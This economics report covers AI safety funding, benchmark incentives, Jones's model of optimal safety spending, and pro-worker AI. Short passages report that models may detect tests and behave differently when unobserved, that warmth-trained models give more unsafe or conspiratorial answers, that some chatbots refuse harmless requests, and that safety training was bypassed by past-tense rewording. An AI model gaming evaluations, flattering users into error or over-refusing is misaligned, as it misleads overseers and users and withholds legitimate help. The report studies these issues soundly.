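Neither kind of rule reduces total safety in Tsoy's model, although weak rules could do so in an earlier model with only one downstream business. Very strict rules can still drive the provider out of the market or discourage businesses from using AI. Tsoy assumes regulators enforce the rules perfectly.

The model covers everyday errors that more training data can steadily reduce, not catastrophes. The industry's profit also leaves out harm to customers and bystanders, so agencies that invest more than the amount that maximises that profit are not necessarily investing too much.

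### Why tests and benchmarks are public goods

Businesses will pay extra for a safer model only if they can tell which model is safer. To tell, they need evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for comparing models. Published benchmark results are a public good because regulators, buyers and researchers can all use them without paying.

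In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) use a simple model to show that a producer who captures only part of a benchmark's value will spend too little on it. For example, if a benchmark's value grows with the square root of spending, a producer who captures a quarter of the value will spend only a sixteenth of the ideal amount.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. A question that every model passes or every model fails can't distinguish between them, so the most useful questions are about as hard as the best models can manage. Models did better than people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, within 18 months of its introduction. Questions can also leak into training data, which lets models memorise the answers. Benchmarks therefore need continual spending, and new questions get more expensive as models improve because fewer people can write them. On micro1,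 a platform that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation, the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This suggests that the necessary experts are scarce, but it doesn't measure the value of better benchmarks, and the figure comes from a company that makes its money from expert labour.

Developers pay for some tests, but they have an incentive to favour those that make their models look good. The main shortage is of independent tests that could produce embarrassing results. Keeping a test's questions secret keeps it useful for longer but makes it harder for outsiders to check. Esposito and Zhang suggest secret questions, published procedures, managers independent of the developers, and steady public funding.

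More money would not solve everything, because researchers do not yet know how to test for some kinds of failure. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models trained to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were still similar to those of more reliable models. Models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested, and they may behave differently when they are not.

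### When the benefits go to other countries

If a government pays for a good safety test, people in other countries can use it too. A government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will spend too little, for the same reason a company does. A very large country might gain enough to pay for the work anyway, but smaller countries have more reason to wait for somebody else to fund it.

Blomquist and colleagues point out that the best way to divide the work among countries depends on the type of work. A new method for proving that a program behaves correctly has to be found only once, so it makes sense to concentrate money on the most promising teams, wherever they are. With monitoring of dangerous AI development, one careless country can put everyone at risk, so extra spending would help more in a country that monitors badly than in one that already does it well. Common testing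 standards need many countries to take part, since developers could otherwise move to places with looser rules.

Competing countries may not want to share what they learn. A better understanding of how a model works can make the model easier to control, but it can also help people build a more powerful one. Blomquist and colleagues think incident-response plans, testing procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content can be kept fairly separate from work on capabilities. They say this is much harder for research on making models reliable or on getting advanced systems to do what people intend.

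There are also objections to treating safety as everybody's responsibility. The few companies and countries that build the most advanced models might use shared responsibility as an excuse to do less themselves. Companies might also invest less if governments expected them to give away the results. Poorer countries worry that safety requirements will slow their development. These are good reasons to be careful about who pays, but the benefits of safety still cross borders.

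### How far the market pays for safety

The best reply to these arguments is that customers want safe products. A newly trained language model only continues the text it is given, which is not much use to most people. Companies therefore train it further to follow instructions, often by having people rate its answers. This makes the model easier to control and much easier to sell. According to Esposito and Zhang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA has called reliability the decisive factor in whether businesses adopt AI. Tsoy's travel agencies pay for safety for the same reason, without needing a regulator to make them.

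Companies also go beyond what customers ask for. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. Companies may do some of this because they fear a scandal or new laws, but that would still be an effect of reputation. Most of these efforts are voluntary, and there is little evidence so far on how well they reduce risk.

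Trout argues that markets are better at preventing accidents that hurt a product's buyers than accidents that hurt other people, especially catastrophic ones. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and so has a stake in the answer, but the reasoning is the ordinary economics of who bears the loss. Applied to AI, it suggests that the market covers some safety problems much better than others:

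| Safety problem | Who bears the cost | How well sales and reputation reward a fix |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores instructions or makes obvious mistakes | The customer, at once | Well |
| A company's chatbot insults people | The company using it | Well |
| The model gives bad advice that sounds right | The user, perhaps without noticing | Partly |
| Criminals use the model for fraud | Strangers | Poorly, unless the developer gets the blame |
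| The model behaves dangerously in ways that tests miss | Possibly nobody until it is too late | Poorly |
| An accident costs more than the developer is worth | Mostly the public | Only up to what the developer could lose |

Customer demand sometimes even discourages safety. Many people would rather use a friendly chatbot than a blunt one, even if the friendly one makes more mistakes. A developer whose chatbot refuses risky requests may also lose customers because it refuses some harmless ones too.

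Commercial work could still help with the more serious problems. If companies learn to make today's models follow instructions reliably, some of the same methods may work on more powerful models later, which is a good reason not to count only research with "safety" in its title. But a method can satisfy customers long before it is dependable enough for dangerous situations. For example, researchers have got around models' safety training by rewording harmful requests in the past tense, a weakness most paying customers would not notice.

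## How much is spent on AI safety research, and how much would be worth spending?

If companies fund only part of the safety work society needs, the remaining gap depends on what others already fund and what more money could achieve. Foundations and other donors committed roughly $500 million to AI safety in 2025 and may commit three times as much in 2026. Governments contribute much less. Companies may well spend more than either, but they don't publish figures that can be totaled.

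The main economic estimate of how much would be worth spending on AI safety research is several percent of US national income, but the calculation appears to contain a mistake about time. Even a corrected version would depend on a guess about how much the spending would reduce risk.

### What foundations and donors give

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. These cover technical safety research, security, and "fieldbuilding", which includes training researchers. The organisation expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

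Much of this money does not pay for research directly. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports giving of $46 million for technical AI safety in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is a little under half of that year's total.

The other funders are smaller and their figures are rougher. Some money also appears twice, because one fund gives through another.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
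|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | over 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Giving in the first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A guess from early grants and plans |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 30 | 30 | The middle of its announced range |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | A rough estimate |
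| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | unknown | |
| Smaller funds | 9 | 30 | Mostly one new fund, Lightcone Commons |
| Total | about 500 | about 1,800 | |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million in 2025, of which *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* attributes about 86 percent, or $30 million, to AI.

The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, probably overstates its funding for safety research. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes more than $130 million of grants that the foundation was finalising in four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, defending important computer systems, making AI models safe, and studying AI's effects on young people. Only the work on making AI models safe is clearly AI safety research. Even without the foundation's money, expected giving in 2026 would be about three times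 the 2025 total.

Seventy percent of the 2025 money came from Coefficient Giving. A change of priorities there would matter more than anything the other funders did.

### Promises and payments

Most of these figures are commitments, which funders can take years to pay in full. Coefficient Giving reports more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. These commitments total more than $138 million but add only about $58 million a year to the two organisations' budgets.

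Some of the money promised for AI safety research may never be paid out. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of that is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on whether Resolution hires successfully and how much computing power it needs.

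The OpenAI Foundation has $167 billion of assets, almost all of it OpenAI shares and rights to shares, but it awarded only about $41 million in 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A Chinese summary of the same reporting, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), adds that the foundation approved $1 billion of grants over the following months and has paid out several hundred million. These grants cover all its causes, including disease research.

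Actual spending on safety in 2026 will therefore be well below $1.8 billion, but payments will continue in 2027 and 2028 even if funders make fewer new promises.

Funding for AI safety may increase greatly. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. This projection covers all causes, and nobody has promised the money to AI safety. Stan also points out the awkward consequence that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies would rise and fall with the value of those companies.

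### What governments and companies spend

The clearest government figure comes from the UK, where the science department, DSIT, allocated £66 million (nearly $90 million) to the AI Security Institute for 2025/26. DSIT plans to provide £60 million a year for the next four years, so the budget will shrink even before inflation. Not all of the money is for research, because the institute also tests models and advises ministers.

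In the United States, the National Science Foundation ran a $20 million safety programme over 2023 and 2024, and Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of it. Government money also reaches safety researchers through ordinary university grants, but no one has identified which of them concern safety.

The British institute and the foundations together account for just under $600 million for 2025, or about a fifth of a cent for each dollar of US private investment in AI that year. Much of that private investment, though, had nothing to do with research.

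Companies say little about their own spending. Zaremba writes that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety but gives no total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for outside researchers and says that the company invests "heavily" in its own work, also without giving a total.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a widely read guide for grant seekers, once estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture together spent $32 million a year on in-house safety work, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied the size of each safety team by an average salary, then doubled the result to cover other costs. The doubling was based on the accounts of two nonprofits, which use far less computing power than AI companies do. A company that spent $10 billion a year on computing and gave 1 percent of it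 to safety would spend $100 million on safety computing alone. The estimate is therefore probably much too low today.

A published figure would also need a common definition of safety work, because one company could count all the training that makes a chatbot follow instructions and another could count none of it.

### Why $100 million is too low for 2024

Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024, so the often-repeated figure of just over $100 million can't be the total the whole world spent that year. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) uses the lower figure. ("3 OOMs" means three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand.)

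The figure probably comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which counts $111.2 million in grants for 2024, including only $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy. The overview covers work on the dangers of very advanced AI and relies on a public database of grants. Its numbers were last updated in January 2025, perhaps before all the 2024 grants had been added to the database. The $63.6 million falls between Open Philanthropy's own figure for technical research, $46 million, and its broader figure of $168 million, so the definition may explain much of the gap.

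Using the broader figure and keeping the rest unchanged raises the total to about $216 million, which still excludes the UK institute and all research inside companies. An earlier projection by a reader of the guide included rough guesses for both and reached $189 million. So donors and the US science agency committed at least $200 million to safety, broadly defined, in 2024, and companies spent an unknown amount on top. The $111 million figure is reasonable only as a count of outside grants under a narrow definition.

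### How many AI papers are about safety

Papers are easier to count than company budgets. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3 percent of accepted papers) to 744 in 2025 (6.1 percent) and 999 in 2026 (8.3 percent). The 2026 count leaves out NeurIPS, which meets at the end of the year.

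The language model read only titles and abstracts, and the line between safety and neighbouring subjects is blurry. The count excludes papers on fairness and on factual accuracy. It also misses research that appears only in blog posts, reports and workshops, where some kinds of safety work are much more common. For example, it includes only nine papers on "control", the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

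The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University searches more broadly and finds a smaller share. It covers English-language articles of every kind, including those on medical uses of AI. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2 percent of AI research. Later data suggest a share closer to 3 percent. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, 21 percent of all safety articles, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on medicine, roughly 10 percent of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles in all.

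So safety makes up a larger share of papers at the leading conferences than of AI research in general, and its share is growing. That doesn't settle whether either share is too small. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported ETO's first finding of 2 percent, but also said that 30,000 papers in five years sounds like a lot for such a young technology.

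The conference count also shows that the funders' totals miss much of the research. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder. The search missed some links, but most of the other papers must have had other support, presumably from universities, companies and general science grants.

### Jones's rule for how much to spend

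The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tried to work out the right amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (He is not the Jones who estimated the returns to innovation with Summers.) When US agencies write safety rules, they value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output of about $85,000 per person. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

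In the model, a typical person has income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk of extinction, and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. Consumption gives satisfaction *u*(*c*). The risk *δ*(*x*) falls as spending rises. If humanity survives, the person's future is worth *V*, which a discount factor *β* converts into today's terms. The person chooses *x* to make the following as large as possible:

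*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*))*βV*.

At the best level of spending, the last dollar does equal good whether the person consumes it or spends it on safety:

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*)*βV*.

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less, and the right side is the value of the extra safety. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *u*′(*c*)*c* gives *x*/*c* on the left. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, *x*/*c* equals *s*/(1 − *s*), and the rule becomes

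*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

- *η* is how strongly risk responds to spending. If *η* is 0.01, spending 1 percent more lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level.
- *δ* is the risk itself.
- *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth.

Jones uses 0.01 for the first term and 1 percent for the second, which he regards as cautious:

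0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

He concludes that it could be worth spending at least 1.8 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), or roughly $500 billion a year in the United States.

### The full model

The response *η* changes as spending grows, because the easiest risks to remove go first. The full model therefore uses a curve:

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*<sub>0</sub> + *φδ*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*αx*</sup>.

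Here *δ*<sub>0</sub> is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the fraction of it that money could ever remove, and *α* is how quickly the money works. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent and arrives after ten years. Money could remove half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones varied the assumptions one at a time:

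| Case | Best spending (share of GDP per year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

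He also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs, but zero in 33 percent.

Spending nothing is best when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. If *ξ* is the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* the number of years before the danger arrives, and *W* the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP, then the best amount is zero when roughly

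*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1.

In the baseline, this comes to 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the result would be 0.3, and optimal spending in the model would be zero.

### A problem with the time units

The baseline answer fails a simple check because the programme would cost about four times as much as it is worth. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones values the average person's remaining life ten years from now at roughly 120 years of income, after discounting, so a reduction of 0.33 percentage points is worth about 0.4 years of income.

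The model's reduction in risk appears to be based on ten years of spending, but its cost on only one. The *T* in the condition above comes from this difference. Jones avoids the problem in his introduction by spreading what people would pay over the years before the danger arrives.

When the cost of all ten years is included, the first dollar spent in the baseline brings only about 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero. The same correction reduces the simple rule's 1.8 percent to about 0.18 percent a year over a decade. That would still be about $50 billion a year, far more than anyone now spends on safety outside companies.

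The corrected model is very sensitive to the initial risk. With Jones's other baseline values, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4 percent, and at 5 percent the best share is about 8 percent of GDP. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Someone who trusts those answers could still use the model to support enormous spending, while someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent could use it to oppose that spending. The survey answers are guesses about something that has never happened, so they are weak evidence on their own.

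### What the next billion dollars would do

Nobody has measured how much safety spending reduces the risk. The model's curve depends on a guess about what spending a full year of US GDP, around $29 trillion, would achieve. That is more than 10,000 times what donors expect to commit in 2026, so the guess is weak evidence of what the next grant would achieve. Early spending could be much more effective than the curve implies, because funders can start with the best projects.

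A break-even calculation is more useful here. At $10 million per life, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by about 1 in 3.4 million. Such a small reduction sounds easy to achieve, which is the best argument for spending more than the world does now. But no experiment could detect a change that small, so a funder could never show that it had happened. The research could even raise the risk if it also made models more powerful or if companies responded by speeding up, as they do in Gan's model.

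Jones's percentages also cover much more than research. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit deaths. Most of that was lost economic activity, such as closed restaurants and cancelled flights. The equivalent for AI could include delaying a profitable model, guarding data centres or enforcing regulations. If slowing AI development were the best protection, the right total could be huge even with a modest research budget.

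Impatient_Longtermist says in a post that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more on AI safety, but this compares Jones's broad category with the narrow 2024 count of research grants. Even if 1 percent of GDP were the right target, it would be about 500 times the $600 million that foundations and the UK institute provided in 2025, and about 150 times what they may commit in 2026. The post also gives the upper end of the range, 8 percent of GDP, as $1.5 trillion, but 8 percent would be about $2.3 trillion.

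A reader of the same post made a different objection, that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell can save a life in a poor country for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times less than the $10 million in Jones's calculation. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was probably writing for American policymakers, who already use the $10 million figure and count only American lives. That is a fair defence. The reader also confused the most a government would pay to save a life with what it costs to save one through AI safety work. If $1 billion lowered the risk of death for all 8 billion people by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, at $125,000 each. A donor who cares equally about everyone alive today would still do better with the $5,000 charities, unless safety work is much more effective than this example assumes or the donor also gives a lot of weight to future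 generations.

Even if the ideal level of spending were far above today's, the next grant could still be a poor one. A field that ought to spend $50 billion a year cannot do so next year if it lacks the researchers and managers to use the money. Coefficient Giving says that by early 2025, money and talent had replaced a lack of promising approaches as the main obstacles to technical safety research. By the time it was committing hundreds of millions of dollars in a month, it named its own staff's time as the main limit on its work. It was still turning down many proposals, including some it considered good.

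## Does the market favour AI that replaces workers?

Unlike safety research, AI that makes workers more valuable has no separate budgets to add up, because it isn't a separate field. The same model can do a worker's job or help the worker do it. There is good evidence that American companies have automated well-paid jobs in ways that wasted much of the benefit, but much thinner evidence that they neglect AI that would help workers. Advocates of such AI also claim that AI is better at helping people than at replacing them, but recent results have weakened that claim for some kinds of work.

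### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues begin with what makes expertise valuable: somebody must need it, and it must be scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn the first job in three days, while the second takes years. The economists sort technologies by what they do to the value of expertise:

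| Kind | What it does | Example | Value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Makes workers better at their present tasks | An electric wire stripper in place of a manual one | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes machines better at their present tasks | A faster electric wire stripper | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Moves tasks from workers to machines | A robot that installs cables | Down | No |
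| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | A fingertip sensor that replaces a blood test | Up for newcomers, often down for experts | Ambiguous |
| Task-creating | Creates work that needs new expertise | Fibre-optic networks | Up | Yes |

Better tools don't always raise pay, because higher output can lower prices. Suppose an electrician installs four cables a day at $100 each, and a new tool raises that to eight. If the price falls to $60 per cable, the electrician's daily income rises from $400 to $480, but if it falls to $40, the income drops to $320.

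The imagined tools for aircraft maintenance show why only the last kind of technology counts as "unambiguously pro-worker". The tool that guides untrained people would leave airlines no reason to keep paying trained mechanics their current median of $79,000. Even the tool that helps trained mechanics may let junior ones compete for work that used to go to senior ones. A third tool, AMT Liftoff, would teach aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which would harm no one's pay because hardly anyone does that work yet. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that this advantage is temporary, since today's trainees may resent a later version that trains their competitors even faster.

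More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. But new jobs do not always pay well. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and paid little for them because the skills were easy to learn. Much of the new work since 1980 has also required more education than the displaced factory and office workers had.

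The categories are hard to apply to real products. One start-up's AI assistant gives cleaners with disabilities advice about their tasks and checks the results. Amazon uses an app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two products are technologically similar, but they call only the first potentially pro-worker, because its designers meant it to give workers more independence. An employer could later use the cleaners' assistant for surveillance.

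### Automating to avoid high wages

Some jobs pay more than their workers could earn elsewhere, and economists call the difference a rent. It can come from a union contract, a licensing rule or an employer's wish to keep staff motivated. Higher pay for rare skills or dangerous conditions does not count as a rent. A company that automates the job saves the whole wage, including the rent, but the economy gains only what the worker then produces in another job.

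Suppose a worker earns $27 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere, where the pay matches what the worker produces. A machine can do the job for $24. The company saves $3 an hour by buying the machine, but the worker loses $7, so the two together are $4 worse off. Automation is wasteful in this way whenever

worker's alternative wage < cost of the machine < present wage.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, build this into a model of the whole economy. Let *μ* be the present wage divided by the alternative wage, and *π* the fraction of the wage bill that the machine saves. Ignoring knock-on effects on other workers, automation raises productivity only if

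*μπ* > *μ* − 1.

In the example *μ* is 1.35, so the machine has to cost less than $20 an hour, a saving of at least 26 percent of the wage.

The economists tested the theory with US data from 1980 to 2016. If companies target jobs with high rents, automation should reduce wages most for fairly well-paid members of each demographic group, because the lowest-paid have no rent to lose. The largest wage losses were between the 70th and 95th percentiles, as the theory predicts. The economists also identified jobs likely to carry rents, using signs such as unusually high pay for similar workers, large pay cuts after layoffs and low quit rates. Workers had moved out of these jobs over time, and the shift was largest among the groups most exposed to automation.

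On average, the jobs lost to automation had paid about 35 percent more than the workers' alternatives. Automation's cost savings raised productivity by 3 percent over the period, but the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of that gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo also attribute 52 percent of the growth in wage inequality between groups to automation, and about a fifth of that to lost rents.

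This is the strongest evidence that companies automate too much, because it identifies a cost they leave out of their decisions. But the data end before ChatGPT and mostly reflect robots and older software. The model also assumes that rents don't adjust. If the worker in the example agreed to take $23 an hour, the company would have no reason to buy the machine. And the study shows that companies automated the wrong jobs, not that they bought too few tools that create new jobs.

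### Developers' habits and ambitions

The other explanations in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* concern the companies that make AI. Developers will build automation if that is what their customers want. Leading AI companies already know how to sell it, and a different kind of product might take years to develop or might compete with their existing ones. Start-ups often depend on these leading companies as suppliers, customers or eventual acquirers, so they have reason to build automation too.

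Many AI researchers also want to build machines that surpass people at every mental task. OpenAI's charter defines its goal as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Acemoglu and colleagues believe this ambition influences which projects get money and attention. Before ChatGPT was released, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) similarly argued that technologists, executives and policymakers all had excessive incentives to automate. He warned that workers would lose bargaining power as machines became better substitutes for them.

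These explanations are plausible but unproven. If tools that create new tasks were more profitable, some competitor should eventually sell them, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the market might correct itself in the long run. They also mention the simpler explanation that such tools may be less profitable or not yet feasible. In that case companies would be right to avoid them, unless the tools had benefits that no customer was paying for.

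### What researchers have measured

Acemoglu and colleagues think companies are neglecting pro-worker AI, but they call this an "informal assessment" and say no authoritative estimates exist. Other researchers have measured parts of the problem.

Patents are the strongest evidence that the market favours AI that replaces workers. *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) describes a classification of 24,758 AI patents from the previous decade, which found that most were better suited to replacing workers than to collaborating with them. In health care, fewer patents covered tools to help staff, such as systems for planning a patient's treatment. But patents only show what inventors thought was worth protecting, and many patented inventions never reach a workplace.

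Data on how people use AI are more mixed. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 77 percent of the records from businesses that had built Anthropic's Claude model into their own software showed automation, mostly businesses handing whole tasks to Claude. Only 12 percent showed people using Claude to learn or to improve their work. In Anthropic's ordinary chat service, automation and collaboration were nearly equal. An earlier count of chats, in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), found 57 percent collaboration and 43 percent automation.

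Building AI into software naturally suits automation, so the 77 percent figure is little evidence of how people use AI in general. The categories can also mislead, because someone who asks Claude to write a whole letter may rewrite it afterwards or use the time saved for more skilled work.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) sorted tasks by how much workers wanted to automate them and how well experts thought AI could do them, then matched the tasks to companies funded by Y Combinator, a large investor in start-ups. The companies were spread fairly evenly across the groups and did not concentrate on the tasks that workers most wanted to automate. This suggests that investors pay little attention to what workers want, but not that they prefer to fund unwelcome automation.

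Employers' plans are hard to classify as either replacing workers or helping them. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports an experiment that changed some employers' beliefs about automation. Those employers became more likely to plan spending on digital skills and AI training. They also expected efficiency gains but planned no substantial wage increases.

None of these studies can show that the market is biased, because nobody knows what share of AI use should be automation. For example, if the best share for business use were 80 percent, the 77 percent figure would be slightly too low.

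### Gans's objection

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks the idea of pro-worker AI contradicts itself, because the definition requires AI to both expand workers' capabilities and make their expertise more valuable. Expertise is well paid partly because few people have it. A technology that expands what workers can do will often spread the expertise to more people, which lowers its price.

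Gans's main example is education. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well. Once schools taught everyone, literacy stopped earning a large premium. Gans doesn't recall anyone complaining that universal education was bad for workers, and doubts that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think so. Yet education makes expertise less scarce, just as an expertise-levelling tool does, so by their standard its effect on workers would be ambiguous too.

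Suppose 100 mechanics earn $80,000 each and 100 assistants earn $40,000 each. A new tool lets the assistants do mechanics' work, and everyone's pay settles at $65,000. The mechanics lose $1.5 million in total, but the assistants gain $2.5 million. If pay settled at $55,000 instead, the workers' combined income would fall from $12 million to $11 million. Gans accepts that this can happen, much as an industry's total profits can fall when a monopoly ends, though few people would defend the monopoly for that reason.

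Gans also doubts that anyone can tell in advance which tools will help. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that an AI assistant for teachers would call for new expertise and might lead schools to hire more teachers. The assistant might also let many more people teach well, which would make it an expertise-levelling tool. AEI's *The Mirage of Pro-Worker AI via Public Policy* uses this point to argue against the government directing technology.

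Finally, Gans says that economists should start with whatever the market fails to price, as they did with pollution from fossil fuels. He struggles to connect the paper's discussion of market failure to the technologies it promotes, and sees no clear link between any such failure and its policy proposals.

### How well the idea survives

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson do not seem to have replied to Gans directly, but they anticipate some of his objection in their paper. They call expertise-levelling tools ambiguous rather than harmful, and say that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" can mean different things. Their example is ride-hailing apps. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the national average. (They put the rise in employment at about 60 percent in the main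 text, but their own figures imply 170 percent.) The apps hurt existing drivers but helped the many people who became drivers, and the economists still decline to call them pro-worker.

This answers the charge of contradiction but makes the label a poor guide for public spending. A tool can fail the test because it hurts a few well-paid experts, even if it helps many more people who earn less. Even supporters of steering technology disagree about which tools to favour. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, the economist Anton Korinek recommends devices that give less-skilled workers step-by-step instructions for complex tasks. These devices closely resemble the aircraft tool that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson use as their example of automation.

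A better reply to the comparison with education is that students keep the skills they learn and can take them to another employer. When a device tells a worker which screw to turn, most of the skill stays in the device, and the employer can hire someone else to use it. If such tools covered most jobs, few workers would have scarce skills to sell. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, consider a future in which machines make human expertise nearly worthless. The main problem would then be how to keep a democracy stable when wages no longer spread income widely, a threat that education has never posed.

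Acemoglu and Restrepo's work also contains a partial answer to Gans's demand for a price that the market gets wrong. In the earlier example, the company ignores the $7 an hour that its worker loses. But that only justifies discouraging the automation of certain well-paid jobs, and does not show that AI that creates new tasks deserves a subsidy.

Automation can also help workers it doesn't replace. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) argues that inequality depends mostly on whose tasks companies automate. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a lawyer who stops reviewing routine documents and spends the time on the client's aims and strategy. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, he disputes that companies rush into automation for small gains. He expects them to reorganise work around AI only where the gains are large, because doing so is difficult.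 He points out that demand for radiologists rose after 2016, despite predictions that AI would replace them.

### Is AI better at helping than at replacing?

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement in most expert work. They argue that a replacement has to be right almost every time, since nobody would accept a spreadsheet that invented numbers. An assistant can make mistakes and still be useful if an expert catches them. In February 2026 they wrote that AI was not ready to automate most expert work.

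Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests how often AI can replace a freelancer completely. It uses 240 projects collected from professionals on Upwork, an online marketplace, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average was 29 hours and $633. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files and does the work alone. Three evaluators then compare the result with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think its work meets the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it.

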